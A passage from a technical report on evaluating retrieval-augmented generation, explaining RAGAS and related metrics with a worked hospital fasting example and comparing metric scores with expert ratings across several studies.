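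Here **q** is the vector for the original question, **g**ᵢ is the vector for the *i*th generated question, *s*ᵢ is the similarity between the two, and *N* is the number of generated questions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The reasoning, according to Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, is that if a response answers a question well, it should be possible to reconstruct the question from the response.

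Suppose the judge writes these three questions from the fasting summary, with made-up similarities:

| Generated question | Similarity to the patient's question |
|---|---|
| How long should I fast before my scan? | 0.86 |
| How long should I fast before my scan, and may I drink water? | 0.91 |
| How should I prepare for my scan, and how long will it take? | 0.78 |

The average is 0.85. None of the questions mentions six hours, so a summary with four hours or a week instead would get much the same score.

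A complete answer can score below 1 on answer relevance. In the documentation's example, "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967" fully answers a question about the date but scores 0.92. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that the summary answers 85% of the question. Scores also depend on the embedding model, so they aren't comparable between studies that used different models.

Incomplete and padded answers both lower the score, because the judge then generates questions that differ from the original.

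In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a version of RAGAS for the programming language R, and point out that a reply such as "I don't know" counts as noncommittal and gets an answer relevance of 0. Such a reply also contains no factual statements to check for faithfulness. Another version, documented in NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, sets the score to 0 only if the judge flags all its attempts as noncommittal. A reply that says the fasting time can't be found but answers the question about water could score 0 or quite well, depending on the judge's flags. Tuning a system to raise answer relevance would therefore encourage guessing, just as yes/no accuracy marks do.

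### Context relevance, precision and recall

In the 2023 version of context relevance, the judge model copies out the sentences from the context that could help answer the question. The score is

$$CR = \frac{\text{number of extracted sentences}}{\text{total number of sentences in the context}}$$

If the five fasting passages have four sentences each and the judge extracts two, the score is 2/20, or 0.10. With ten sentences per passage, the score would drop to 0.04, although the patient's answer would be just as easy to find in the first sentence of the manual page. The formula measures the share of the context that is relevant, so a context can score 1.0 while answering only half of the question. Es and colleagues also found that ChatGPT often had trouble picking out the right sentences, especially from long contexts.

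Context precision measures ranking. The judge marks each passage as useful or not, and the formula in Ragas' *Context Precision* is

$$CP = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_k\,v_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k}$$

where *K* is the number of passages, *v*ₖ is 1 if the passage at rank *k* is useful and 0 if it isn't, and *P*ₖ is the share of useful passages among the first *k*. In the fasting example, the useful passages are at ranks 1 and 3. One of the first one is useful, and two of the first three, so the score is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If the leaflet had ranked second, the score would have been 1.0.

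Rehman and colleagues note that passages ranked below the last useful one don't affect context precision. The search could return another fifty useless passages after the leaflet and still score 0.83. NVIDIA's *RAG Evaluation Metrics*, a guide to running RAGAS on the company's software, describes context precision as "Whether all retrieved chunks are relevant to the question", which the formula doesn't measure.

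The standard version of the metric compares each passage with a reference answer. Another version, called context utilization, compares it with the summary. The choice can matter a great deal for the fasting example:

- With a reference answer that says four hours, a strict judge might reject the outdated manual. The leaflet at rank 3 would then be the only useful passage, and the score would be 1/3.
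- Without a reference answer, a judge might also accept the second passage, because the summary's statement about forty minutes came from it. All of the first three passages would then be useful, and the score would be 1.0. In this version, padding in the summary can make the search look better.

Context recall always needs a reference answer. The judge splits the reference into claims and checks each one against the context:

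$$\text{context recall} = \frac{\text{reference claims that the context supports}}{\text{all reference claims}}$$

The reference answer for the patient is "Fast for four hours. You may drink water until two hours before." The passages support the second claim but not the first, so context recall is 1/2.

This metric is also vulnerable to a judge's outside knowledge. Ragas' *Context Recall* gives an example in which the reference includes the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the only passage is "Paris is the capital of France." The score shown is 1.0, although the passage doesn't mention the tower. A team can test its own judge for this by giving it a few true claims that the passages don't support.

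RAGAS can calculate recall without a judge model if each document has an identifier. Experts list the documents that a full answer requires, and the software counts how many of them the search found. For the fasting question, they would list the current manual and the leaflet. The search found only the leaflet, so recall is again 1/2. This method avoids distortion from a judge model's memory, but it works only if the old and new editions have different identifiers.

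### Factual correctness

Factual correctness compares the summary with the reference answer. The judge splits both into claims and sorts them into three groups:

- true positives (TP), claims in the summary that are also in the reference
- false positives (FP), claims in the summary that are not in the reference
- false negatives (FN), claims in the reference that are not in the summary

Ragas' *Factual Correctness* offers three scores based on these counts:

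$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

In the fasting summary, only the rule on water matches the reference. The wrong fasting time, the scan's length and the advice about images are false positives, and the missing four-hour rule is a false negative. Precision is therefore 1/4, recall is 1/2, and F1, the default score, is 1/3.

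Two of those three "false" positives are true. The metric penalises them because the reference answer doesn't include them, and this can put summaries in the wrong order. A summary that gives the correct fasting time, the rule on water and six other true facts about the scan gets an F1 of 0.40, while a two-sentence summary with the wrong fasting time and the right rule on water gets 0.50. Recall would rank them correctly, at 1.0 and 0.5, but it would ignore a false statement on any subject that the reference doesn't cover. Reporting precision and recall separately is better than relying on the default.

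Two settings control how the judge splits the text. Atomicity determines how finely it divides each sentence, and coverage determines how much detail it keeps. Ragas suggests low values of both when only the key information matters, as in summarization. Low coverage could be risky for a hospital, because it might reduce "You may drink water until two hours before" to "You may drink water", and the judge would no longer check the time limit.

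Answer correctness, one of the scores that failed to compute in the Mayo Clinic study, combines a summary's factual overlap with the reference and its similarity in meaning. A summary that differs from the reference by a single number can therefore gain credit for its wording.

### Which scores catch the wrong fasting time

The next table compares the original summary with one from a system that found the current manual. The manual page ranks first in both cases, and the only difference is that in the second, the page and the summary both give four hours.

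| Score | Needs a reference answer? | Outdated manual, "six hours" | Current manual, "four hours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | No | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Answer relevance | No | 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| Context relevance (2023) | No | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Context precision | In its standard version | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Context recall | Yes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Factual correctness, recall | Yes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
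| Factual correctness, F1 | Yes | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The context precision figures assume that the judge marks the manual and the leaflet as useful in both cases. Context recall and factual correctness reflect the error, while faithfulness, answer relevance and the 2023 context relevance metric do not. However, if the reference answer were copied from the outdated manual, both recall scores would be 1.0.

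Together, the scores can also help locate the fault. Context recall of 0.5 means the search didn't find everything the answer needed. If the search had found the current manual and the model had still written six hours, context recall would be 1.0, while faithfulness and factual correctness (in recall mode) would both be 0.5. The hospital would then need to check the model or its prompt.

A summary that gave the correct four hours but left out the point about water would also score 0.5 on factual correctness in recall mode, the same as the one with the wrong fasting time. Someone has to read the judge's verdicts on the individual claims to tell an omission from a dangerous error.

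### Newer metrics that ask the judge for a grade

RAGAS no longer includes the 2023 context relevance metric in its original form. An early documentation page, Ragas' *Context Relevancy*, still used the sentence formula, but Ragas' list of metrics for version 0.1.21 omitted the metric. Ragas later added a metric called context relevance that is calculated differently.

The RAGAS documentation page *Nvidia Metrics* describes the current version. The judge grades the whole context twice, with differently worded prompts, as 0 (not relevant), 1 (partially relevant) or 2 (completely relevant). RAGAS then halves each grade and averages the two. According to the page, this is cheaper than extracting sentences and avoids mistakes about where sentences begin and end. It also describes the new method as more robust, but gives no test results.

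The documentation says the change preserves the metric's "core evaluation objective", but this is doubtful. The old metric gave the fasting context 0.10 because most of the context's sentences were unnecessary. In the documentation's example of the new metric, two passages that together answer the question get full marks, so the fasting context could plausibly score anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0. A team that upgraded its software might think its search had improved greatly. Ragas' *Migration from v0.3 to v0.4* adds to the confusion by describing the metric as the percentage of the context that is relevant, which fits the old formula.

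The same family includes two other graded metrics. Response groundedness compares the summary with the passages and also uses grades from 0 to 2. The fasting summary would probably get a 1 from both prompts, for a score of 0.5. Answer accuracy compares the summary with a reference answer and uses grades of 0, 2 and 4. Its second prompt swaps the summary and the reference. The wrong fasting time should lower this score, but it isn't clear whether a judge would rate the summary partly correct (2) or inaccurate (0).

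These metrics need less computation than checking every claim, but they return a score without reasons. They are also coarse, because averaging two three-point grades gives only five possible scores. A summary with one harmless unsupported sentence and one that is half invented could both count as "partially grounded".

In November 2026, the latest version listed on the toolkit's download page, *Supercharge Your LLM Application Evaluations* (Ragas, 2026), was 0.4.3, released on 13 January. Since version 0.4, a metric can return an explanation with its score, and users can replace the judge's instructions and examples with their own. The migration guide says that examples from the user's own field improve accuracy by 10–20%, but doesn't say how this was measured. The guide also lists the AspectCritic metric as removed, although the download page still uses it in its main example.

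A RAGAS score means little unless the study also reports the library version, the judge model, the embedding model, the settings and any changes to the prompts. If a study reports only "RAGAS context relevance, 0.8", readers can't tell which formula it used.

### How other tools differ

*RAGChecker* (2024) describes a tool that splits the response and a reference answer into claims and checks them against other texts. LlamaIndex, which makes software for building retrieval-augmented systems, describes the tool's overall scores as precision, recall and F1. These follow the same logic as factual correctness, so the fasting summary should again get 1/4, 1/2 and 1/3. RAGChecker also has separate metrics for the search and for the model's use of the passages.

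To compute its version of context recall, DeepEval, a toolkit from Confident AI, requires the question, the summary, the reference answer and the passages. RAGAS requires all of these except the summary. DeepEval also returns a reason for the score.

Tools can score summaries differently even when their metrics share a name. HexDocs' *Faithfulness Metric*, which documents a third-party version of DeepEval for the programming language Elixir, lets the judge decide that the context supports a claim, contradicts it, or isn't enough to verify it. The advice about earlier images is unverifiable in this sense. The fasting summary therefore scores 4/4 if a tool subtracts points only for contradictions, and 3/4 if it also subtracts them for unverifiable claims.

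RAGVUE needs the question, the passages and the summary but no reference answer. (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026), in *RAGVUE*, contrast it with tools such as ARES, which also uses human labels.) Its judge breaks the question into parts, here the fasting time and the rule on water, and checks which parts the passages and the summary cover. The fasting example would get these scores:

| RAGVUE metric | What it counts | Fasting example |
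|---|---|---|
| Retrieval relevance | Passages that the judge rates at least 0.7 out of 1 for usefulness | 2/5 |
| Retrieval coverage | Parts of the question that the passages cover | 2/2 |
| Answer completeness | Parts of the question that the summary covers | 2/2 |
| Strict faithfulness | Claims that the passages fully support | 3/4 |

This distinguishes useless passages from missing information, which context precision doesn't do. But all four scores miss the outdated rule. Strict faithfulness requires names and dates to match the passages exactly, and "six hours" does match. Such a strict judge might also wrongly reject the Super Bowl response because the passage uses another name for the game.

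RAGVUE can also run a metric with several judge models or settings and report how closely the scores agree, calculated as 1 minus the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If three judges gave the fasting summary 0.75, 0.75 and 1.0 for faithfulness, the agreement score would be 0.75. Murugaraj and colleagues warn that close agreement doesn't make the judges correct. For the fasting summary, every judge that reads the manual page should mark six hours as supported.

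On 100 artificial examples in the RAGVUE paper, RAGVUE's strict faithfulness score averaged 0.40 and RAGAS faithfulness averaged 0.52. This shows that RAGVUE is stricter, but not that it is right more often. The paper also describes RAGAS as checking only for direct contradictions, but the published RAGAS prompt has the model judge whether the context supports each statement. RAGAS took about 18 seconds per example and RAGVUE about 19. At that speed, 200 summaries would take roughly an hour, while the physicians in *CQA-Eval* needed four to eight minutes per answer.

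### The original validation

Es and colleagues tested their three metrics on WikiEval, a dataset they built from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT wrote a question about the introduction to each page and answered it using that introduction. The researchers then created a worse alternative for each quality the metrics measure. Two annotators chose the better version in each pair, and the researchers counted how often that version also had the higher RAGAS score.

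They also tried two simpler methods, asking ChatGPT either to rate each version from 0 to 10 or to choose between the two.

| Quality | How the researchers made the worse version | RAGAS | Rating from 0 to 10 | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | ChatGPT answered without the page | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Answer relevance | A prompt asked for an incomplete answer | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
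| Context relevance | They added sentences, mostly from linked pages | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

RAGAS clearly did better than the alternatives, which were weak. Tossing a coin would score about 0.50, and choosing directly scored lower than that on answer relevance. RAGAS used GPT-3.5 Turbo as its judge, which is now long out of date, so these figures are little evidence of how a current judge would perform.

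The sample was also small. If each figure covers 50 pairs, the 95% Wilson intervals are 56% to 81% for context relevance and 65% to 87% for answer relevance. The 0.95 for faithfulness can't be a simple count out of 50, because that would require 47.5 correct choices. Giving half a point for a tied score would explain it, but the paper describes how ties were handled only for the 0-to-10 ratings.

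The larger problem is that the researchers made the contrasts on purpose. ChatGPT's training data ended before the events on these pages, so without the page it mostly had to guess or decline. A metric could pass this test by distinguishing guesses from answers based on the page. The hospital needs it to detect one unsupported number in an otherwise faithful summary, which is much harder. The context relevance test was even easier for the formula, because adding sentences increases the denominator and so lowers the worse context's score unless the judge extracts more sentences from it. RAGAS still chose correctly only 70% of the time.

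WikiEval's pairwise comparisons also test only whether a metric scores the better answer higher. A metric that gave every good answer 0.3 and every bad one 0.2 would get a perfect result. WikiEval therefore can't show whether a faithfulness score of 0.75 is high enough to accept a summary, or whether scores for different questions are comparable.

The annotators were fluent in English, had clear instructions, and agreed on 90–95% of the pairs before discussing the rest. That is adequate for deciding which of two answers follows a Wikipedia page more closely. But the paper doesn't describe them as specialists in the subjects of the pages, and nobody asked them whether the answers were true. We therefore can't tell from their choices whether a RAGAS score would agree with a radiographer who knows that the fasting rule has changed.

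## Comparing metrics and experts summary by summary

A hospital can check whether RAGAS scores match a radiographer's judgement by scoring the same summaries both ways and comparing the results one summary at a time. Four studies from 2026 made this kind of comparison for retrieval-augmented answers. Their results range from 99% agreement to a correlation of 0.14, and much of the spread comes from what the researchers asked people to judge and which statistic they reported.

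### Setting up the comparison

Experts should rate the same property that the metric measures, using the same texts. To test RAGAS faithfulness, they must judge each summary only against the retrieved passages. If a radiographer marks "fast for six hours" as unsupported because the rule has changed, they have judged accuracy instead, so their mark is no evidence against the faithfulness score.

The experts and the judge model should also judge the same units, because the score depends on how the model splits the summary. Giving the experts the model's own list of statements ensures this, and lets the team see which statements caused each disagreement. But the comparison then no longer tests the splitting. The experts would not notice if the model had dropped a detail, such as the time limit on drinking water, so someone should compare a sample of the lists with the original summaries.

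A team can compare yes/no marks directly. If the experts use five grades and the metric returns a number between 0 and 1, a rank correlation works without conversion. To measure agreement as well as order, the team has to convert the metric's scores to grades. It should choose the cut-offs before it sees the experts' ratings, so that it can't pick the ones that make the metric look best.

The study should also measure the experts' agreement with each other on the same items, as a ceiling for the metric, and give an interval for every coefficient. For a correlation *r* from *n* summaries, the usual method first converts *r* to

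$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and converts both limits back. A correlation of 0.50 has an interval of 0.26 to 0.68 with 50 summaries, and 0.39 to 0.60 with 200. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites earlier work on summarization metrics that also found wide intervals. The formula works badly when most summaries get full marks, and a bootstrap is safer then. It should draw whole questions at random rather than single statements, because statements from the same summary tend to share its faults.

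### Where RAGAS and two annotators disagreed

Rehman and colleagues tested ragR, their version of RAGAS, on 90 questions they wrote, 30 each about an anatomy textbook, a UNESCO policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers from five passages per question and also served as the judge model.

Two annotators then judged the same units that RAGAS had evaluated: 450 passages, 130 statements from reference answers, 383 statements from the generated answers, and the 90 generated answers. They worked separately, could not see RAGAS's output, and had instructions to ignore outside knowledge. The paper doesn't describe them as subject specialists, but checking whether a passage supports a statement mostly takes careful reading.

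Across the four metrics and three documents, RAGAS gave the same mark as the annotators 80% to 99% of the time. For faithfulness, they agreed at least 90% of the time, which Rehman and colleagues call very strong agreement. But kappa was close to zero for the policy brief and low for the other two documents.

The published figures for agreement, kappa and AC1 fit only one set of counts, which the lower half of this table shows.

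| Faithfulness | Anatomy | Policy brief | *Alice* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 131 | 175 | 77 | 383 |
| Raw agreement, RAGAS and annotators | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.3% | |
| Kappa, RAGAS and annotators | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.30 | |
| Kappa, the two annotators | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.75 | |
| Both annotators marked unsupported | 5 | 7 | 5 | 17 |
| Only one annotator marked unsupported | 6 | 8 | 3 | 17 |
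| RAGAS marked unsupported | 11 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| RAGAS and both annotators | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| RAGAS and only one annotator | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

RAGAS and the annotators seldom marked the same statements as unsupported. Both annotators rejected 17 statements, and RAGAS also rejected four of them (24%, Wilson interval 10% to 47%). RAGAS rejected 17 statements in total, 11 of which both annotators had accepted. For the policy brief, RAGAS rejected only one statement, which both annotators thought the passages supported.

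Kappa tends to be low when nearly every statement is supported, as Rehman and colleagues point out, but this can't fully explain RAGAS's low kappa, because the two annotators reached 0.60 to 0.75 on the same statements. Raw agreement is less informative here, because a program that marked every statement as supported would have agreed with the annotators 93.9%, 93.7% and 91.6% of the time, which is better than RAGAS on all three documents. A hospital that used RAGAS to find invented advice would miss most of it.

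RAGAS did better on context precision, which depends on whether each passage is useful. Useful and useless passages were both common, so chance agreement was less of a problem, and RAGAS's kappa with the annotators was 0.59 to 0.72. This was still clearly lower than the annotators' kappa with each other, which was 0.89 to 0.93.

Results for context recall varied by document, with a kappa of 0.83 for the policy brief and 0.35 for anatomy. In *Alice*, RAGAS marked five of the 30 reference statements as unsupported. One annotator accepted all 30, and the other rejected only one, which RAGAS had marked as supported. The judge, GPT-4o mini, is a small model from 2024, so a current model might do much better on all of these.

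### Converting scores to grades, and what to do with abstentions

The annotators rated answer relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1, while RAGAS returns an average cosine similarity. Rehman and colleagues counted similarities below 0.25 as 0, those from 0.25 to 0.75 as 0.5, and anything higher as 1. They set these cut-offs, halfway between neighbouring grades, before comparing the results with the annotators' ratings.

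That prevents cherry-picking, but it doesn't make the two scales equivalent. Two questions about the same scan will usually have fairly similar vectors, so an answer could leave out something important and still score above 0.75. Also reporting a rank correlation for the unconverted scores would show how much the results depend on the cut-offs.

In this study, though, a lack of variety in the ratings was a bigger problem. The annotators gave every answer about anatomy and the policy brief the top rating. RAGAS marked down three of the 30 anatomy answers and six of the 30 policy brief answers, so all nine counted as errors. For *Alice*, the annotators marked down a few answers, but RAGAS marked down different ones, and weighted kappa was −0.07.

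Rehman and colleagues used only questions that the documents could answer. Unanswerable questions would have tested how RAGAS scores refusals instead of how well it scores answers.

A few correct refusals can reverse the correlation between a metric and expert grades. Suppose a system answers 81 questions. The experts' grades average 3.8 out of 5 (standard deviation 1.2), and the RAGAS relevance scores average 0.85 (standard deviation 0.10). The two correlate at 0.50. The system also correctly declines 15 unanswerable questions, and the experts give each refusal a 5 while RAGAS scores it 0. Over all 96 replies, the correlation drops to −0.22, although it is still 0.50 for the 81 answers.

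Leaving abstentions out of the correlation is therefore right, but the hospital should still report them in a separate table showing how often the system answered or declined when the passages contained an answer and when they did not. RAGAS relevance scores can't replace that table, because correct and evasive refusals both score zero.

### One business system, four toolkits

In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) tested metrics from four toolkits (RAGAS, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik) at the telecoms company Orange. Employees wrote 96 questions in French from 479 internal documents, which did not contain the answers to 15 of the questions. GPT-3.5 answered each question from five retrieved passages. The paper does not name the judge model, so readers can't tell whether a stronger judge would have changed the results.

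Two employees graded each answer. They were experts in language technology, not in the company's products, and one had helped to create the questions. They gave a single grade for both factuality and relevance:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Factual and relevant, with the right amount of detail |
| 4 | Factual, but with too little useful information or too much that is unimportant |
| 3 | Partly correct, or "I don't know" when an answer was available |
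| 2 | Factually incorrect |
| 1 | Off-topic |

The two raters' grades correlated at 0.85. The four scores called "faithfulness" or "hallucination" correlated weakly with the average grade, while RAGChecker's scores, particularly its recall, correlated very strongly.

Brabant had expected the weak result because the faithfulness scores don't use the reference answer, so they miss errors like the outdated fasting time. The weak correlation means the scores are a poor substitute for an overall grade. It doesn't show that they fail to measure how well the passages support a summary, because nobody rated that.

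The 15 unanswerable questions also make the correlation harder to interpret. A correct "I don't know" deserves a high grade but contains no claims for a faithfulness metric to check, so the correlation depends partly on the score each toolkit returns for an empty list of claims. Brabant reports one correlation per metric for all 96 questions, without a separate figure for the 81 answerable ones.

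### When a metric measures the question instead of the answer

RAGChecker's claim recall score correlated with the grades for generated answers at about 0.7, which is suspiciously high because the score doesn't use those answers. It measures how much of the reference answer the retrieved passages support. A direct measure of retrieval, the share of words from the correct passages that the search found, correlated with the grades at only 0.35.

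Brabant doubts that good retrieval alone explains the 0.7, and suggests that claim recall may partly reflect how easy the questions were. Because easy questions tend to get good answers, a metric that measured only how easy a question was would correlate with the experts' grades. But it would give every system the same score, so it would be useless for comparing them.

In this invented example, the metric reads only the question:

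| Question | Metric's score for both systems | Experts' grade, system A | Experts' grade, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the imaging department? | 0.9 | 5 | 4 |
| May I drink water before my scan? | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| How long should I fast? | 0.4 | 3 | 2 |
| Can I have the scan with my pacemaker? | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |

For either system alone, the metric correlates with the grades at 0.99. But system A is better on every question, and the metric can't detect this difference. Testing only system A would make the metric look almost perfect.

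Brabant's remedy is to have at least two systems answer each question and compare scores only between answers to the same question. Researchers can calculate a correlation across systems for each question and average the results. With two systems, each correlation can only be 1 or −1, or undefined if there is a tie, so it is simpler to count how often the metric gives the higher score to the answer that the experts graded higher. Researchers can also subtract each question's average from its scores and grades before pooling them.

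Machine translation researchers have used deliberately uninformative metrics to test methods of comparing metrics with human ratings. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes one metric that sees only the source text, not the translation, so a sound comparison should give it no credit. In one comparison, it scored 0 on two of the four measures but 0.262 on another, which placed it 13th among the metrics.

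Rating answers from several systems takes more expert time per question. If a hospital's experts have time for 200 ratings, they can rate two answers to each of 100 questions instead of one answer to each of 200. This is usually worthwhile if the metric will be used to compare versions of the system. The result still depends on which systems the hospital chooses, and comparing two that always use the same passages can't show whether a retrieval metric works.

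Length can mislead in the same way as difficulty. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) had a model answer 50 questions from the same passages with instructions to be brief, neutral or detailed. RAGAS faithfulness, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, averaged 0.82 for the brief answers (about 40 tokens, or word pieces), 0.86 for the neutral ones (62 tokens) and 0.64 for the detailed ones (249 tokens). If experts also give long answers lower grades, for whatever reason, part of the correlation between metric and expert scores in a study that mixes lengths will come from length alone. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) advises researchers to rule out confounding factors before they treat a correlation as evidence that a metric measures a particular quality.

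### Was the Orange study right to avoid kappa?

Brabant measured the two raters' consistency with Pearson's correlation, arguing that Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa are poorly suited to ordered grades. This is true of the unweighted versions, but weighted kappa, introduced in 1968, does suit ordered grades, and Rehman and colleagues used it for their three-point ratings.

Pearson's correlation also ignores differences in strictness between raters. This hardly matters for the study's main purpose, because the study averages the two grades, and a constant difference between raters doesn't affect a correlation. It would matter if Orange used the grades to decide which answers were good enough to show to staff. Reporting weighted kappa alongside the correlation would have covered both uses.

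Brabant also uses 0.85 as an estimate of the best result a metric could achieve. That is too low, because the study compares metrics with the average of two raters, and an average is more reliable than either rater alone. If two raters correlate at ρ and make independent errors, a perfect metric would correlate with their average at

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}}$$

which is 0.96 for ρ = 0.85. The alternative is to compare the metric with each rater separately and average the two results, as Rehman and colleagues did. The raters' own 0.85 would then be a fair benchmark.

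### Low correlations in the Q-CARE study

Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, introduced a rival tool, Q-CARE, and compared it with RAGAS and three others. They took 320 questions from eight public datasets, half with a definite answer and half open to many good answers. Eight language models answered every question from the same ten passages. All the tools used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, as the judge.

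| RAGAS score | Human score used for comparison | Questions with a definite answer | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | Average share of the question's parts that each passage covers | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Answer relevance | Share of the question's parts that the answer covers | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | Share of the answer's claims that a passage supports | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The human scores behind these correlations are unusual because nobody rated a whole answer, so the correlations may be less damning than they look. GPT-5 split the questions into parts and the answers into 7,907 claims. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, then marked whether a passage answered part of a question, whether a claim was relevant to that part, and whether a passage supported a claim. The workers had passed an English test but weren't experts in medicine,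 finance or the other subjects. Three of them labelled each pair of texts, and they agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.80 to 0.89).

The researchers then calculated the human scores by putting these labels into Q-CARE's formulas. This gives Q-CARE an advantage over every other tool, because the human scores are what it would have produced if people had done the judge model's checking. Its correlations with those scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.69.

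The first two rows of the table each pair a metric with a human score for a different quality. Padding in an answer lowers RAGAS answer relevance, for instance, but not the human score for completeness. The faithfulness measures are closer, but RAGAS checks claims against all the passages at once, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers checked one passage at a time. From the manual and the leaflet together, a model could correctly work out that a patient on a six-hour fast may drink water for the first four hours, though no single passage supports that claim. RAGAS could accept the claim, but the workers would have to reject it.

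That can't fully explain RAGAS's weak result. RAGChecker's faithfulness score used the same judge and was compared with the same human scores, yet it reached 0.56 on open questions, while RAGAS reached 0.14. On questions with a definite answer, the two were about level, at 0.28 and 0.31. The wording of a tool's instructions and the way it splits an answer evidently matter more when answers are longer. Open answers averaged 4.7 claims, and the others averaged 1.5.

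Choi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these correlations. If the 1,280 answers to the open questions were independent, the interval for the correlation of 0.14 would be 0.09 to 0.19. But there are eight answers to each of 160 questions, and if those eight were nearly identical, the interval would widen to between −0.02 and 0.29. The researchers could also have used the eight answers per question to remove the effect of question difficulty, which remains in a correlation that pools all the answers.

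### Why faithfulness results differ so much

Levy and colleagues found far better agreement between metric and experts. Two domain experts with experience of evaluating retrieval-augmented systems scored the faithfulness of 50 answers from 0 to 1, using the same rules as RAGAS and only the retrieved passages. RAGAS scores, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, correlated with the two experts' scores at 0.83 (confidence interval about 0.72 to 0.90) and 0.77 (about 0.63 to 0.86). The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.96, so RAGAS agreed well with the experts, but clearly less than they agreed with each other.

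Other statistics from the same 50 answers are less flattering.

| | Expert 1 and expert 2 | Expert 1 and RAGAS |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Kendall's correlation | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Kappa, after splitting scores at 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Scores within 0.1 of each other | 80% | 54% |

Pearson's correlation depends heavily on the few answers with very low scores, and RAGAS separated those from the rest almost as well as a second expert would. Kendall's correlation weights every pair of answers equally. Most of the answers were fairly good, and RAGAS was much less reliable at ranking those. A hospital could reasonably use such a score to find badly unsupported summaries, but not to decide whether a summary scoring 0.85 is better than one scoring 0.75.

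The judge model probably explains part of the difference between this study and the others. When Choi and colleagues ran Q-CARE with different judges, the correlation for claims with supporting passages on open questions was 0.15 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 with GPT-5 mini. The mix of good and poor answers also matters. The experts in Levy and colleagues' study gave an average faithfulness score of about 0.72, so the sample included plenty of poor answers, whereas people's scores in the ragR study averaged above 0.9.

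An agreement figure from one team's judge and documents therefore only weakly predicts the agreement another team will get with its own. The hospital has to test its own judge on a sample with enough unsupported statements to show whether the judge catches them. The hospital can plant some in the sample, as in the test of human raters.

### Scores with and without a reference answer

An Italian study from 2024 gave an early sign that reference answers make a large difference. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Oro, Granata and colleagues had three subject experts grade answers from 1 to 5 and settle disagreements by discussion. The questions covered books, films and Italian asset management, with 50 on each. The table gives Spearman's correlation between these grades and two RAGAS scores.

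| RAGAS score and judge | Reference answer? | Books | Films | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Answer correctness, GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Answer relevance, GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Answer relevance, GPT-4 Turbo | No | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

The score with a reference answer did much better on books and films. The finance questions were harder, often needing information from several paragraphs, and their reference answers were longer. For these questions, the reference helped only with the stronger judge.

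The next table puts these results beside those from 2026. The coefficients are of different kinds, so only large differences between rows mean anything.

| RAGAS score | Reference answer? | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Context precision | Yes | Kappa 0.59 to 0.72 (Rehman and colleagues) |
| Context recall | Yes | Kappa −0.03 to 0.83 (Rehman and colleagues) |
| Answer correctness | Yes | Spearman 0.05 to 0.79 (Oro and colleagues) |
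| Faithfulness | No | Kappa −0.01 to 0.30 (Rehman and colleagues); Pearson 0.14 and 0.31 (Choi and colleagues); Pearson 0.77 and 0.83 (Levy and colleagues) |
| Context relevance | No | Pearson 0.22 and 0.24 (Choi and colleagues) |
| Answer relevance | No | Weighted kappa −0.07 to 0 (Rehman and colleagues); Pearson 0.28 and 0.44 (Choi and colleagues); Spearman 0.15 to 0.48 (Oro and colleagues) |

Answer relevance is the most consistently weak metric, with no result above 0.5 from any judge or set of raters. Faithfulness varies most, and its best results came from the study with the strongest judge. Apart from that study, scores that use a reference answer have the highest results, but they can also fail badly.

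Reference answers help most when a question has one right answer. In Choi and colleagues' study, RAGChecker's recall score, which counts how many of the reference answer's claims a reply contains, correlated with completeness at 0.42 for questions with a definite answer and 0.17 for open ones. A reference answer to an open question lists only some of the possible good points, so a reply that makes others scores lower. Long summaries usually answer open questions, so the high correlations for short factual answers probably overstate how well these scores would work on long summaries.

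Some of the advantage also comes from how people rated the replies. Oro and colleagues' annotators saw the reference answer while grading, so they and the metric compared each reply with the same text. If that text was outdated, both could make the same error, and the study would count it as agreement.

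## Comparing metrics and experts on whole systems

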